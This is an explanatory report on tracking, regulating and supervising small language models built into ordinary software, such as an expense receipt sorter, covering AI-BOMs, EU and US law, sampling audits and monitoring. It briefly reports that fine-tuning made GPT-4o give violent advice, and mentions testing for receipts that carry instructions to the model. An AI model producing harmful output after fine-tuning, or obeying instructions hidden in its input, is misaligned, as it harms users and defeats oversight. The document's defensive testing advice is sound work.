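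### When the program chooses its model later

A vendor typically makes a component list when it builds a program, but the program may not choose its model until it runs. The expense program might use the on-device model on a new phone and a server on an old one, or send difficult receipts to a larger model. A provider might also point an existing model name to a new model, as Google did with its Gemini preview.

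Friedman and Leiserson accept that an AI-BOM can identify the parts used to build a system but can't fully capture what the system is doing at a particular moment. The problem is greatest for agents, which may connect to new tools and services as they work.

Listing the models is manageable when the program chooses from a fixed set. If an expense company sends 95% of receipts to its small model and 5% to a large one, it can list both and state when the program uses each. To identify which model sorted a particular receipt, it would still need a log of each call.

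When a provider points a model name to a different version, the vendor should issue a new software bill of materials (SBOM) as soon as the version returned with an answer differs from the one listed.

Changes to settings are easier to overlook. CISA expects a new SBOM for each software version or update, but a vendor may not count a new model name in a settings file as an update. The employer's contract could require a new record whenever the vendor changes the model, the adapter or the prompt.

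CISA warns that online services change so often that a separate SBOM for every update could overwhelm both vendors and customers. It suggests that vendors provide snapshots of a service's components through an API. An employer's software could fetch the expense program's record every night and alert someone if the model's version had changed. This nightly check would still miss a model that the vendor switched on in the morning and off before the evening.

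An organisation cannot make a complete list in advance if a program lets users or an agent choose from the thousands of models on a site such as Hugging Face. It could restrict the choice to models it has approved, or check the logs afterwards to see which ones the program used.

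## Which existing laws reach small built-in models?

When an employer asks a vendor which models a program contains, getting an answer depends mostly on the vendor's goodwill, because guidance such as the G7's list is voluntary. Laws can compel an answer, but only from the companies they cover. Some laws apply to a model because of its size, usually measured by the computing used to train it, while others apply to a program because of its purpose, however small the model inside.

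The European Union's AI Act contains both types of rules. It came into force in August 2024, and the Digital Omnibus on AI amended it in July 2026, postponing some duties and weakening others.

### Where the AI Act draws its size line

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that supply *general-purpose AI models*, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. That definition is hard to apply to a particular model, so the European Commission added a numerical test in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Under this test, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video.

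The threshold is only indicative. The European Commission's *General FAQ* allows exceptions because some models above it may not be general enough, and some below it may be.

Engineers estimate training compute with a rule like the one for inference:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The multiplier is 6 instead of 2 because training also requires calculating how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as producing the prediction.

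| Model | Training tokens | Operations | Above 10²³? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 10 trillion | 6 × 10²² | No |
| 3.8 billion parameters | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² | No |
| 3 billion parameters | 10 trillion | 1.8 × 10²³ | Yes |

The 3.8-billion-parameter model is one of the guidelines' examples, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, and its figures match those of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the guidelines cite eight reference models, with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters. Some small models are therefore above the threshold and others below it, and the model behind the receipt sorter could fall on either side. An earlier draft set the threshold at 10²², according to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on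 obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). That threshold would have covered all three models in the table.

The result can also depend on how a company counts compute. Another model in the guidelines' examples has 1 billion parameters but took 6.5 × 10²³ operations, an estimate based on 370,000 hours of data-centre chip time. Under the rule above, it would have needed more than 100 trillion training tokens to reach that figure. The chips probably did other work that the rule leaves out, such as running a larger model for distillation. DLA Piper adds that distilled and quantized versions must count the original model's compute, so a small model with a very large teacher could be above the line even if its own training took little compute.

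Since August 2025, the producer of a general-purpose model has had to prepare technical documentation for the authorities, explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build it into their products, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. The explanation would be useful to the expense company. However, the documentation and explanation duties don't apply to models with public weights and a free, open-source licence unless they pose "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced models. Many of the small models that vendors download are therefore exempt from these two duties.

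### Fine-tuning almost never counts

A vendor that fine-tunes someone else's model could in principle become the provider of a new general-purpose model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the Commission would treat the vendor as a provider only if the change significantly affected the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is fine-tuning with more than one-third of the compute used to train the original model.

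For the 3-billion-parameter model in the table, the one-third threshold is 6 × 10²² operations. Suppose the expense company fine-tunes it on 45,000 receipts, or about 25 million tokens. This takes 4.5 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than 1/100,000 of the threshold. To cross it, the company would need 3.3 trillion tokens, or more than 16 years of its customers' receipts.

A vendor often doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the vendor can then use one-third of a fixed threshold instead. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the guidelines set that threshold at 10²³, and one-third of it is about 3.3 × 10²². The expense company would still be about 70,000 times below that figure.

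The rule spares thousands of ordinary software companies from writing documentation meant for model producers. But compute is a poor measure of how much fine-tuning changes a model. In the Mastercard study, fine-tuning raised one model's score from 2.5% to 94.6%, and fine-tuning on 6,000 programming examples was enough to make GPT-4o give violent advice. The formal test is still whether the change is significant, but a vendor so far below the compute threshold has little reason to check.

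### What the Act requires for sorting receipts

The Act's rules on *AI systems* have no size limit. They cover software that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions, which includes the receipt sorter but probably not the fixed list of merchants it replaced. The company that sells the system under its own name is the "provider", so the expense company is the provider even if another company trained the model.

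Most of the EU AI Act's demanding duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Sorting receipts isn't on the list, which leaves two lighter sets of duties.

One duty concerns staff training. The original Act required providers and deployers to ensure, as best they could, that their staff understood AI well enough. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, requires them to take measures to support that understanding but not to guarantee any particular level. An employer that doesn't know its software contains a model can't train staff to use that model.

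The other concerns transparency. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that these duties have applied since 2 August 2026 despite the delays elsewhere. Providers must make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious. An employee who uploads a photograph and sees "Meals" appear in a box is filling in a form, and the expense company could reasonably argue that this isn't direct interaction with an AI system.

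Providers also have to mark AI-generated text in a way that software can detect, and those with systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to comply. Systems that help with standard editing or don't substantially change the input or its meaning are exempt, which covers many built-in jobs, such as proofreading. Summaries are harder to classify, because a faithful one might be exempt, but Apple's false headlines plainly changed the meaning.

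The AI Act probably doesn't require a vendor that sells the receipt sorter in the EU to tell the employer or the employees that the sorter uses a language model.

### When the same labels judge employees

Annex III's entry on employment includes systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour. If the expense company added a feature that scored how likely each employee was to be cheating, the entry would cover it, even if the feature used the same 3-billion-parameter model and the same receipts.

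The vendor might try to use the exemption from high-risk status for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare for a later assessment. But such a system is always high-risk if it profiles people. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as reliability or behaviour, so a score for honesty would almost certainly count.

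A vendor that claims the exemption has to document its reasons and register the system in a public EU database. Under the Digital Omnibus, the entry no longer has to include a summary of those reasons. Authorities can still ask for the full assessment, but an employer or journalist would see only which exemption the vendor claimed.

| Duty under the AI Act | Who has it | Sorting receipts | Judging employees | Applies from |
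|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support staff's understanding of AI | Vendor and employer | Yes | Yes | 2 February 2025, weakened in July 2026 |
| Tell people they are interacting with AI | Vendor | Probably not | Depends on the design | 2 August 2026 |
| Register the system | Vendor | No | Yes | 2 December 2027, in practice |
| Assign trained people to oversee the system, and monitor it | Employer | No | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
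| Keep the system's logs for at least six months | Employer, if it controls them | No | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Tell workers and their representatives before using the system | Employer | No | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Register the use of the system | Public employers only | No | Yes | 2 December 2027 |

Before the amendment, the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The postponement clause doesn't mention the article on registering systems, but that article has little to apply to until the high-risk categories take effect.

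Many systems will have longer to comply. If a vendor puts a high-risk system on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly after that date. The expense company could launch its scoring feature in November 2027 and keep selling it. It is unclear whether retraining the model every month would count as a significant design change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

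### What the duties assume the employer knows

A vendor of a high-risk system must supply instructions for using it, so the employer would learn about the model from those instructions. The problem arises when the employer itself changes the system's purpose.

Suppose the employer exports a year of expense categories and investigates the ten employees with the most client entertainment expenses. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, which include managing risks, testing the system and documenting how it works. An employer that thinks the categories come from a fixed list would not know it had taken on these duties.

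The employer might argue that the sorter still only sorts receipts, since any judging happens in the spreadsheet. That argument is plausible if a person looks at each receipt before doing anything else, but much weaker if the employer chooses whom to investigate from the count alone.

If the employer does become the provider, it will need the vendor's help. Under the version of the Act marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the vendor must give the employer adequate documentation, information about known limits and failures, and access for testing. The amendment also introduced fines for vendors that refuse. But the vendor has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. One sentence in the terms of sale might be enough, and many vendors will probably add it.

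The duty to keep logs has a similar gap. If the sorter runs on the vendor's server, the employer doesn't control the logs, and if it runs on employees' phones, there may be no logs.

Data protection law sometimes gives the employer the missing information. Under the GDPR, a vendor that handles receipts for an employer must tell the employer before passing them to another company. If the vendor began sending receipts to an outside model provider, the employer should receive a notice naming that company, though not necessarily the model. If the vendor ran the model on its own server or on the employee's phone, no new company would handle the data, so the employer would get no notice. The rule behind the complaint about Chrome's 4-gigabyte file also applies to models of any size, but it protects the device's owner and doesn't require a list of models.

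Who enforces the Act also depends on who made the model. Under the amended Act, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. It would supervise Apple's notification summaries if Apple's model counts as general-purpose. National authorities would supervise an expense program built on somebody else's model.

### Does the Cyber Resilience Act cover models?

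The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of hardware and software, comes closer to a general duty to list components. Its annex, which cyberresilienceact.eu reproduces, requires manufacturers to identify the components in their products, including by drawing up an SBOM in a common machine-readable format. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* says manufacturers had to start reporting vulnerabilities and incidents on 11 September 2026. The rest of the Act, including the SBOM duty, applies from 11 December 2027.

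The duty doesn't depend on whether a product is high-risk or whether anyone thinks of it as AI, so it should apply to an expense app on an employee's phone. It is less clear whether the SBOM has to include the model. The Act defines a component as software or hardware, and software as something that consists of computer code. The library that loads the model is plainly code, but a file of weights is mostly numbers, so a vendor could argue that it is data. A customer could reply that the weights determine what the program does, and that an attacker could change its behaviour by replacing them, just as by rewriting the code.

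The customer's argument seems better suited to a law about security, but the definitions don't settle the matter. The Commission could settle it in guidance, though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Product Compliance Institute's *Draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) mentions that future guidance may cover how the Act interacts with the AI Act.

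The file formats for a software bill of materials (SBOM) can already describe a language model. Garberding (2026) shows an SBOM entry with the name, version and licence of Meta's Llama 3.1, which a free OWASP tool produced.

Even if models count, the duty has gaps. The SBOM only has to cover the product's "top-level" components, so the expense company could list its fine-tuned receipt sorter and leave out the model the sorter was built from. The company has to show the SBOM to authorities that ask for it, but not to customers.

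Coverage also depends on where the model runs. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) says the Act covers software products and the remote processing they rely on, but not services that a company provides only remotely. The Act would normally cover both a phone app and the vendor's server behind it, but probably not an expense program that employees use only through a web browser. If the app calls an outside provider's model, that model probably isn't part of the product, because the vendor didn't design the software that runs it.

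### American laws for the largest models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to *frontier models*, which it defines as general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York amended its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, to follow the same approach.

Training the 3-billion-parameter model in the table takes 1.8 × 10²³ operations, less than 1/500 of the threshold. To reach the threshold, the producer would have to train the model on about 5,600 trillion tokens. High revenue alone doesn't bring a model under these laws, so a small model from a company as large as Apple or Google would almost certainly stay outside them.

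An Illinois law instead applies according to how AI is used. Since January 2026, employers there have had to notify employees when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal. Whatever the model's size, this could cover the receipt sorter if the employer used its labels to help decide whom to discipline. As in the EU, the employer can give notice only if it knows the labels come from AI.

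### The dispute over compute thresholds

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that training compute is a useful guide to risk. Models trained with more compute make fewer errors in predicting text, and models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable. A more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues harmful goals, and more people are likely to use it. Developers can also estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test.

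This reasoning fits the harms that California's law is meant to prevent. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Imposing the same rules on a company whose model categorizes lunch expenses would make little sense.

The main technical objection is that developers need less and less compute to reach a given level of capability. By the rule above, training Phi-3-mini took about 1/34 as many operations as training Google's PaLM, which had a similar MMLU score two years earlier. This comparison overstates the saving, because some of Phi-3-mini's training text came from larger models whose compute isn't included. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, a model trained with 1.8 × 10²³ operations would match today's 10²⁶-operation models in less than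 six years. Small models may well hit a limit before then, since 3 billion parameters can hold only a limited amount of knowledge, but a fixed threshold would gradually miss more of the models it was meant to cover.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission must adjust this threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it necessary, and it can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission seems unlikely to designate a small model for its impact, even one on hundreds of millions of phones, because the Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match the most advanced models.

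The other objection is that small harms add up. If the receipt sorter misfiles 30,000 receipts a day, or changes how much tax thousands of companies pay, the total harm could be large even though no single incident would fall under a frontier law.

This is a good reason to regulate small models, but lowering the thresholds would be a poor way to do it, because the harm depends on how the labels are used, which can't be determined from training compute. A lower threshold would also put the duties on the model's producer, which may not know that the expense program exists. It would help the employer more to require software vendors to tell customers about any language model in a program and to give notice before changing the model. None of the laws above clearly requires this for an ordinary receipt sorter.

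## How can people supervise a model that makes millions of small decisions?

Supervising the receipt sorter depends mostly on what the expense company and its customers choose to do, but they can't check every answer. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people compared values supposedly extracted by AI with the tables they came from. Each check took about 55 seconds on average. At that speed, checking a million receipts a day would take about 15,300 hours of work daily, or more than 1,900 people working eight-hour shifts. A practised reviewer might need only five seconds per receipt, but choosing a category by hand takes about as long, so the model would save no time.

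The employee who uploads a receipt sees the model's answer and can correct it. But people often accept wrong suggestions, and the vendor learns of a correction only if its program reports it. To find out how often the model is wrong, the company needs to check a sample of its answers.

### What a random sample can show

Suppose an accountant checks 300 random receipts and finds no errors. If the model's true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean sample is

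(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If the error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 checks would be about 4.9%, and at higher error rates it would be smaller. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is no more than about 1%. In general, the 95% upper limit on the error rate after n checks without an error is roughly 3/n.

At a million calls a day, a 1% limit on the error rate still allows 10,000 errors a day. Lowering the limit to 0.1%, or 1,000 errors a day, takes about 3,000 checks that find no errors. At 55 seconds each, the 300 checks for a 1% limit take less than five hours, and 3,000 take about 46. A vendor with a billion calls a day would need no more checks for the same limit, though each percentage point would represent far more errors.

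The accountant will probably find some errors. If 300 checks turn up nine errors, or 3%, the sorter's true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5% to 5.5%. A sample of 300 is also too small to detect small changes reliably. To have an 80% chance of noticing a rise from 3% to 4%, the company would need to check about 5,300 receipts before an update and another 5,300 after it.

Running both versions of the model on the same receipts and checking only those where the versions disagree takes much less work. If they disagree on 2% of receipts, checking 300 of the disagreements is enough to estimate the change in the error rate to within about a quarter of a percentage point.

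Random sampling is a poor way to find rare, serious errors. If a model processes a million receipts a day, a mistake that affects one in 100,000 happens about ten times a day, but a random sample of 3,000 receipts has only a 3% chance of including one. Raising that chance to 95% would require checking about 300,000 receipts.

The company should instead look where a mistake would do the most damage. If 1% of receipts are for more than 500 euros, there are 10,000 of them a day. Checking 300 of these and finding no mistakes suggests that the group has at most about 100 mistakes a day. The company should also do extra checks on receipts from unfamiliar merchants and on answers with low confidence. Developers can write test cases for problems that may not have happened yet, such as a receipt containing instructions to the model. The company should keep all these results separate from the random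 sample, because difficult receipts would make the overall error rate look too high.

### When the reviewer misses the error

This arithmetic holds only if reviewers recognise every error they see. Beck and colleagues tested how well people do this by showing 2,784 participants ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a value "according to the AI", but the researchers had prepared these values by hand to control the errors. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as a wrong digit, and about 77% of values from the wrong cell. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to apply the rules of the task.

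Telling a staff meal from client entertainment also requires rules. If accountants caught only 31% of the sorter's errors, 300 checks that found no errors would support an upper limit of about 3.2% on the true error rate, instead of 1%. Accountants know their rules better than the participants did, so this estimate is probably too pessimistic. But a receipt for two meals doesn't show who ate the second one, and sometimes only the employee knows the right answer.

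Participants made fewer corrections when they had to type in the right value. They also rejected fewer correct values, so their overall accuracy didn't fall. A bonus for the best performers made no clear difference, and people with favourable views of AI missed more errors. Four of the seven scored values were wrong, so participants had much more reason to stay alert than an employee whose expense program is right 97% of the time.

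Automation bias is excessive trust in automated answers, and researchers disagree about how common it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that it appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. A review of earlier research, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Several of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker when experts did tasks that matched their own work, which is more encouraging for accountants than for employees filing expenses.

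People can also trust a model too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. The rate of automation bias was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice.

Those participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, whereas the expense program fills in the box first. Asking employees to choose first would defeat the purpose of the feature. But the company can hide the model's category from the accountants who check the sample until they have chosen their own.

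### Setting up supervision

A team would probably adopt several practices, including sampling, in the order below. The vendor and the employer can each do only part of the work.

| Practice | Software vendor | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Rank uses by consequence | Knows what it designed the categories for | Knows what it does with them |
| Fix the model's version | Can do so for its own weights, but otherwise depends on the provider or platform | Can ask for notice of changes |
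| Test before each change | Can test every version it controls | Can test its own receipts, given early access |
| Sample the answers | Only if it receives the receipts | Can compare the receipts and categories in its accounts |
| Log decisions | Can record the version and confidence | Can keep the final category and any correction |
| Offer appeals and an off switch | Builds them | Decides appeals and when to switch off |
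| Report incidents | Combines reports and warns other customers and the model producer | Reports patterns to the vendor |

Ranking uses by their stakes comes first because it determines how much effort the other steps deserve. Filling in a box on a form is a low-stakes use, but choosing whom to investigate for fraud is not. The vendor can't rank a use it doesn't know about, so the employer has to review the ranking whenever someone finds a new purpose for the categories.

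The vendor then fixes, or *pins*, the model's version so that test results stay valid. Sharma and Mehta recommend also pinning the serving software and the library that constrains the answer's format. A vendor that relies on the operating system's model can't pin it, but can retest after each update and record which version each phone used.

Before each change, the vendor tests the new version on *held-out* receipts, which it has never used for training. Because some categories are rare, collecting 300 receipts for each of the six categories is better than drawing 1,800 at random. The vendor should regularly replace some of these receipts, or it may choose versions that just happen to do well on that set.

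The next stage is a *shadow test*, in which the new version processes a copy of live traffic but customers never see its answers. If it does well, the vendor releases it and keeps the old version ready. Sharma and Mehta suggest returning to the old version automatically if the share of answers in the correct format falls by more than 2 percentage points, or if the slowest responses take over 20% longer. These triggers would not detect a model that put expenses in the wrong category, such as lunches under travel, if its answers were still fast and correctly formatted. The company could add triggers for an unusual mix of categories and for a sharp rise in employees' corrections.

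Once the new version is live, the company takes regular samples and logs each decision so it can find and correct the affected receipts if it discovers a fault. *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a survey of 91 practitioners, reports that monitoring strains storage. This is less of a problem for a receipt sorter because its prompts are short.

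Software can let people appeal a category with something as simple as a menu beside the box. If the category contributed to a fraud investigation, someone should examine the original receipt and ask the employee about it, without treating the model's answer as evidence. Where a program can make payments, Sharma and Mehta propose having a second model or a person check each payment first.

Switching off the sorter can bring back the old merchant list or leave the box empty. Sharma and Mehta recommend a separate switch for each customer, so the vendor can respond to one employer's problem without affecting the rest. Somebody also has to be responsible for using the switches, because a company that can disable a feature may still take weeks to do it, as happened with Apple's false headlines.

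Misfiling the same restaurant at 50 employers counts as an incident, though misfiling one lunch hardly does. Each employer might see only one or two of the errors, so the vendor has to combine their reports. Incident reporting is still immature, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST. Participants in NIST's workshops were unsure where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to a security flaw, and saw few incentives to report anything.

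### How much evidence is there that monitoring works?

Most of these practices come from ordinary software engineering, and few people have tested how well they work for deployed language models. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring method or tool.

| Evaluation | Sources |
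|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 45 |
| Offline or controlled tests | 24 |
| Live production | 9 |

For generative AI, most of the evidence came from outside academic publishing and from vendors' claims about their own tools. The review also found that software can detect problems and send alerts largely automatically, but people still do much of the configuration, investigation and repair. An expense company that buys a monitoring tool will therefore still need staff to act on its alerts.

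None of the sources covered a whole system from input to final use, and this gap matters even for a receipt sorter. If the text-recognition code misreads "Trattoria" as "Tractor", that error may lead the model to choose the wrong category, and someone who monitors only the model will look for the problem there instead of in the text-recognition code.

Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025. A common obstacle was that monitoring teams had no correct answers to check the model's answers against, or got them late and at high cost. One workshop participant expected people to answer pop-up surveys only when they were unhappy. Such accounts help identify practical problems, but they don't measure how many errors any method prevents.

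### Logging answers on private devices

If a vendor checks an on-device model by collecting every prompt and answer, users lose the privacy of running it locally. This is less of a problem for business expenses, because the employer needs the receipts for its accounts anyway and can check a sample of them. It is a much bigger problem for a personal-finance app or notification summaries, where no employer holds a copy of the data.

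A log that stays on the phone avoids some of the conflict. It could record the model's version, its answer and any correction, and the user could choose to send the vendor a single entry when something went wrong. At 200 bytes an entry, 60 receipts a year would take 12 kilobytes. The log would have to cover more than the seven days that Windows keeps, because many employees file expenses monthly.

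Such a log would help resolve an individual complaint but would be of little use for estimating the overall error rate, since people mostly send in bad answers. Users can also delete the log or lose the phone. The vendor could ask a random group of users to share a few receipts, but those who agreed might differ from those who refused.

Aggregated statistics can fill part of this gap. Each phone could report only whether the employee changed the category, without sending the receipt. The vendor could then compare correction rates before and after an update. Rao and colleagues describe monitoring tools that aggregate data to protect privacy, and cite a trade-off between privacy and detail. For example, a total for an office of three may reveal much more about each employee than a total for 10,000 people.

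The phone can protect individuals further by adding randomness to its reports. Suppose it flips a virtual coin for each receipt. On heads it reports truthfully whether the employee changed the category, and on tails it reports "yes" or "no" at random. If the true correction rate is c, the expected share of "yes" reports is

½c + ¼

The vendor can work backwards from this share to estimate c, but it can't tell whether any particular "yes" is true. With a million reports and a true rate of 2%, its estimate would normally be within 0.2 percentage points. With the 12,000 receipts that one employer handles in a year, the margin is about 1.6 points, which is too wide to be useful. The method therefore suits a vendor or platform with many users. It protects people less well if their phones report often, because many noisy answers together can reveal a pattern.

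A fall in the correction rate could mean that the model has improved or that employees have stopped checking. To tell which, the company still needs some receipts with known correct answers.

### Track every model, or only the important ones?

Supporters of a complete list argue that nobody can rank a model they don't know about. Minard and Mellendorf, the Crowe consultants, advise companies to assume that their software contains AI unless they can prove otherwise. A full list also helps when a use changes or someone discovers a flaw in a base model. The case for tracking only consequential uses is that staff have limited time, and a list that included every spelling checker would be long, dull and soon out of date.

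The US Office of Management and Budget lets agencies list common uses of AI in off-the-shelf products collectively because it considers requiring a separate report for every use "impracticable". For deployed high-impact uses, it asks agencies about testing, independent review, monitoring, staff training, a fail-safe and an appeal process.

OMB's purchasing rules are narrower. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) exempts common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors. To decide whether a product is exempt, agencies consider whether it is widely available to the public and has substantial purposes other than AI. An ordinary expense program would probably qualify, but a version customised for one agency might not. The receipt sorter could therefore belong in an agency's inventory and still be exempt from the purchasing rules.

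NIST's workshops also left open the question of when an AI feature in a commercial product is too marginal to need monitoring, which Rao and colleagues list among the unanswered questions.

The cost depends on what tracking involves. Suppose an employer has 100 programs with built-in models, five of which affect important decisions.

| Approach | Staff time per year |
|---|---|
| Check 300 answers a month from all 100 programs | 5,500 hours |
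| Check 300 answers a month from the five important programs | 275 hours |
| Keep a short record of all 100, at two hours each | 200 hours |

Combining the last two takes 475 hours, less than a tenth of the time needed to check everything. This is probably the best approach for most employers. It is close to what Minard and Mellendorf recommend, which is to catalogue every AI feature but reserve closer review for the risky ones. The employer would learn about new models without having to review file-name suggestions as closely as hiring decisions.

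If the receipt sorter slightly distorts the tax bills of thousands of companies, none of them may consider the feature important enough to check. The vendor should therefore check a sample of decisions from even its low-stakes features. One set of 300 checks covers all its customers, so it takes very little work per customer.

### What to ask for in a contract

An employer that tracks only consequential uses still has to find out when a model appears, so both approaches depend on notice from the vendor. A contract clause could require this notice, and a 2024 OMB memo offers an example. According to Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Guidance to Advance Federal AI Acquisition*, the memo directed agencies to require contractors to notify them and get their acceptance before adding new AI features. OMB replaced the memo in April 2025 and told agencies to consider whether contractors should have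 to disclose any AI they use in their work that the agency did not request.

A right to disable the model would make notice more useful. The employer should be able to turn off the receipt sorter and keep using the rest of the program at no extra charge. The clause should also cover any substitute, because the program might otherwise send receipts to a server when the on-device model is off. If the vendor already has a separate off switch for each customer, offering this right should cost it little.

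Contracts also need to settle who may use the receipts to improve AI models. OMB's newer memo calls for contracts that permanently prohibit vendors from training publicly or commercially available AI on an agency's non-public data without the agency's explicit consent. A private employer could ask for the same protection, but the expense company needs customers' corrections to improve its sorter. They could agree that the company may use the corrected categories after removing personal data, or that it may use the receipts for testing but not for training.

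A firm with 200 employees probably can't negotiate any of this with a large vendor. Governments and big companies have more bargaining power, and vendors may find it easier to offer everyone the terms those customers get than to maintain separate versions of the program.

Too many notices would also be useless. If each of the employer's 100 programs had one model that changed monthly, the employer would receive 1,200 notices a year and soon stop reading them. The contract could require a direct warning only for a new AI feature, a new company handling the data or a significant change in accuracy. Routine version changes could go in a machine-readable record such as an AI-BOM.
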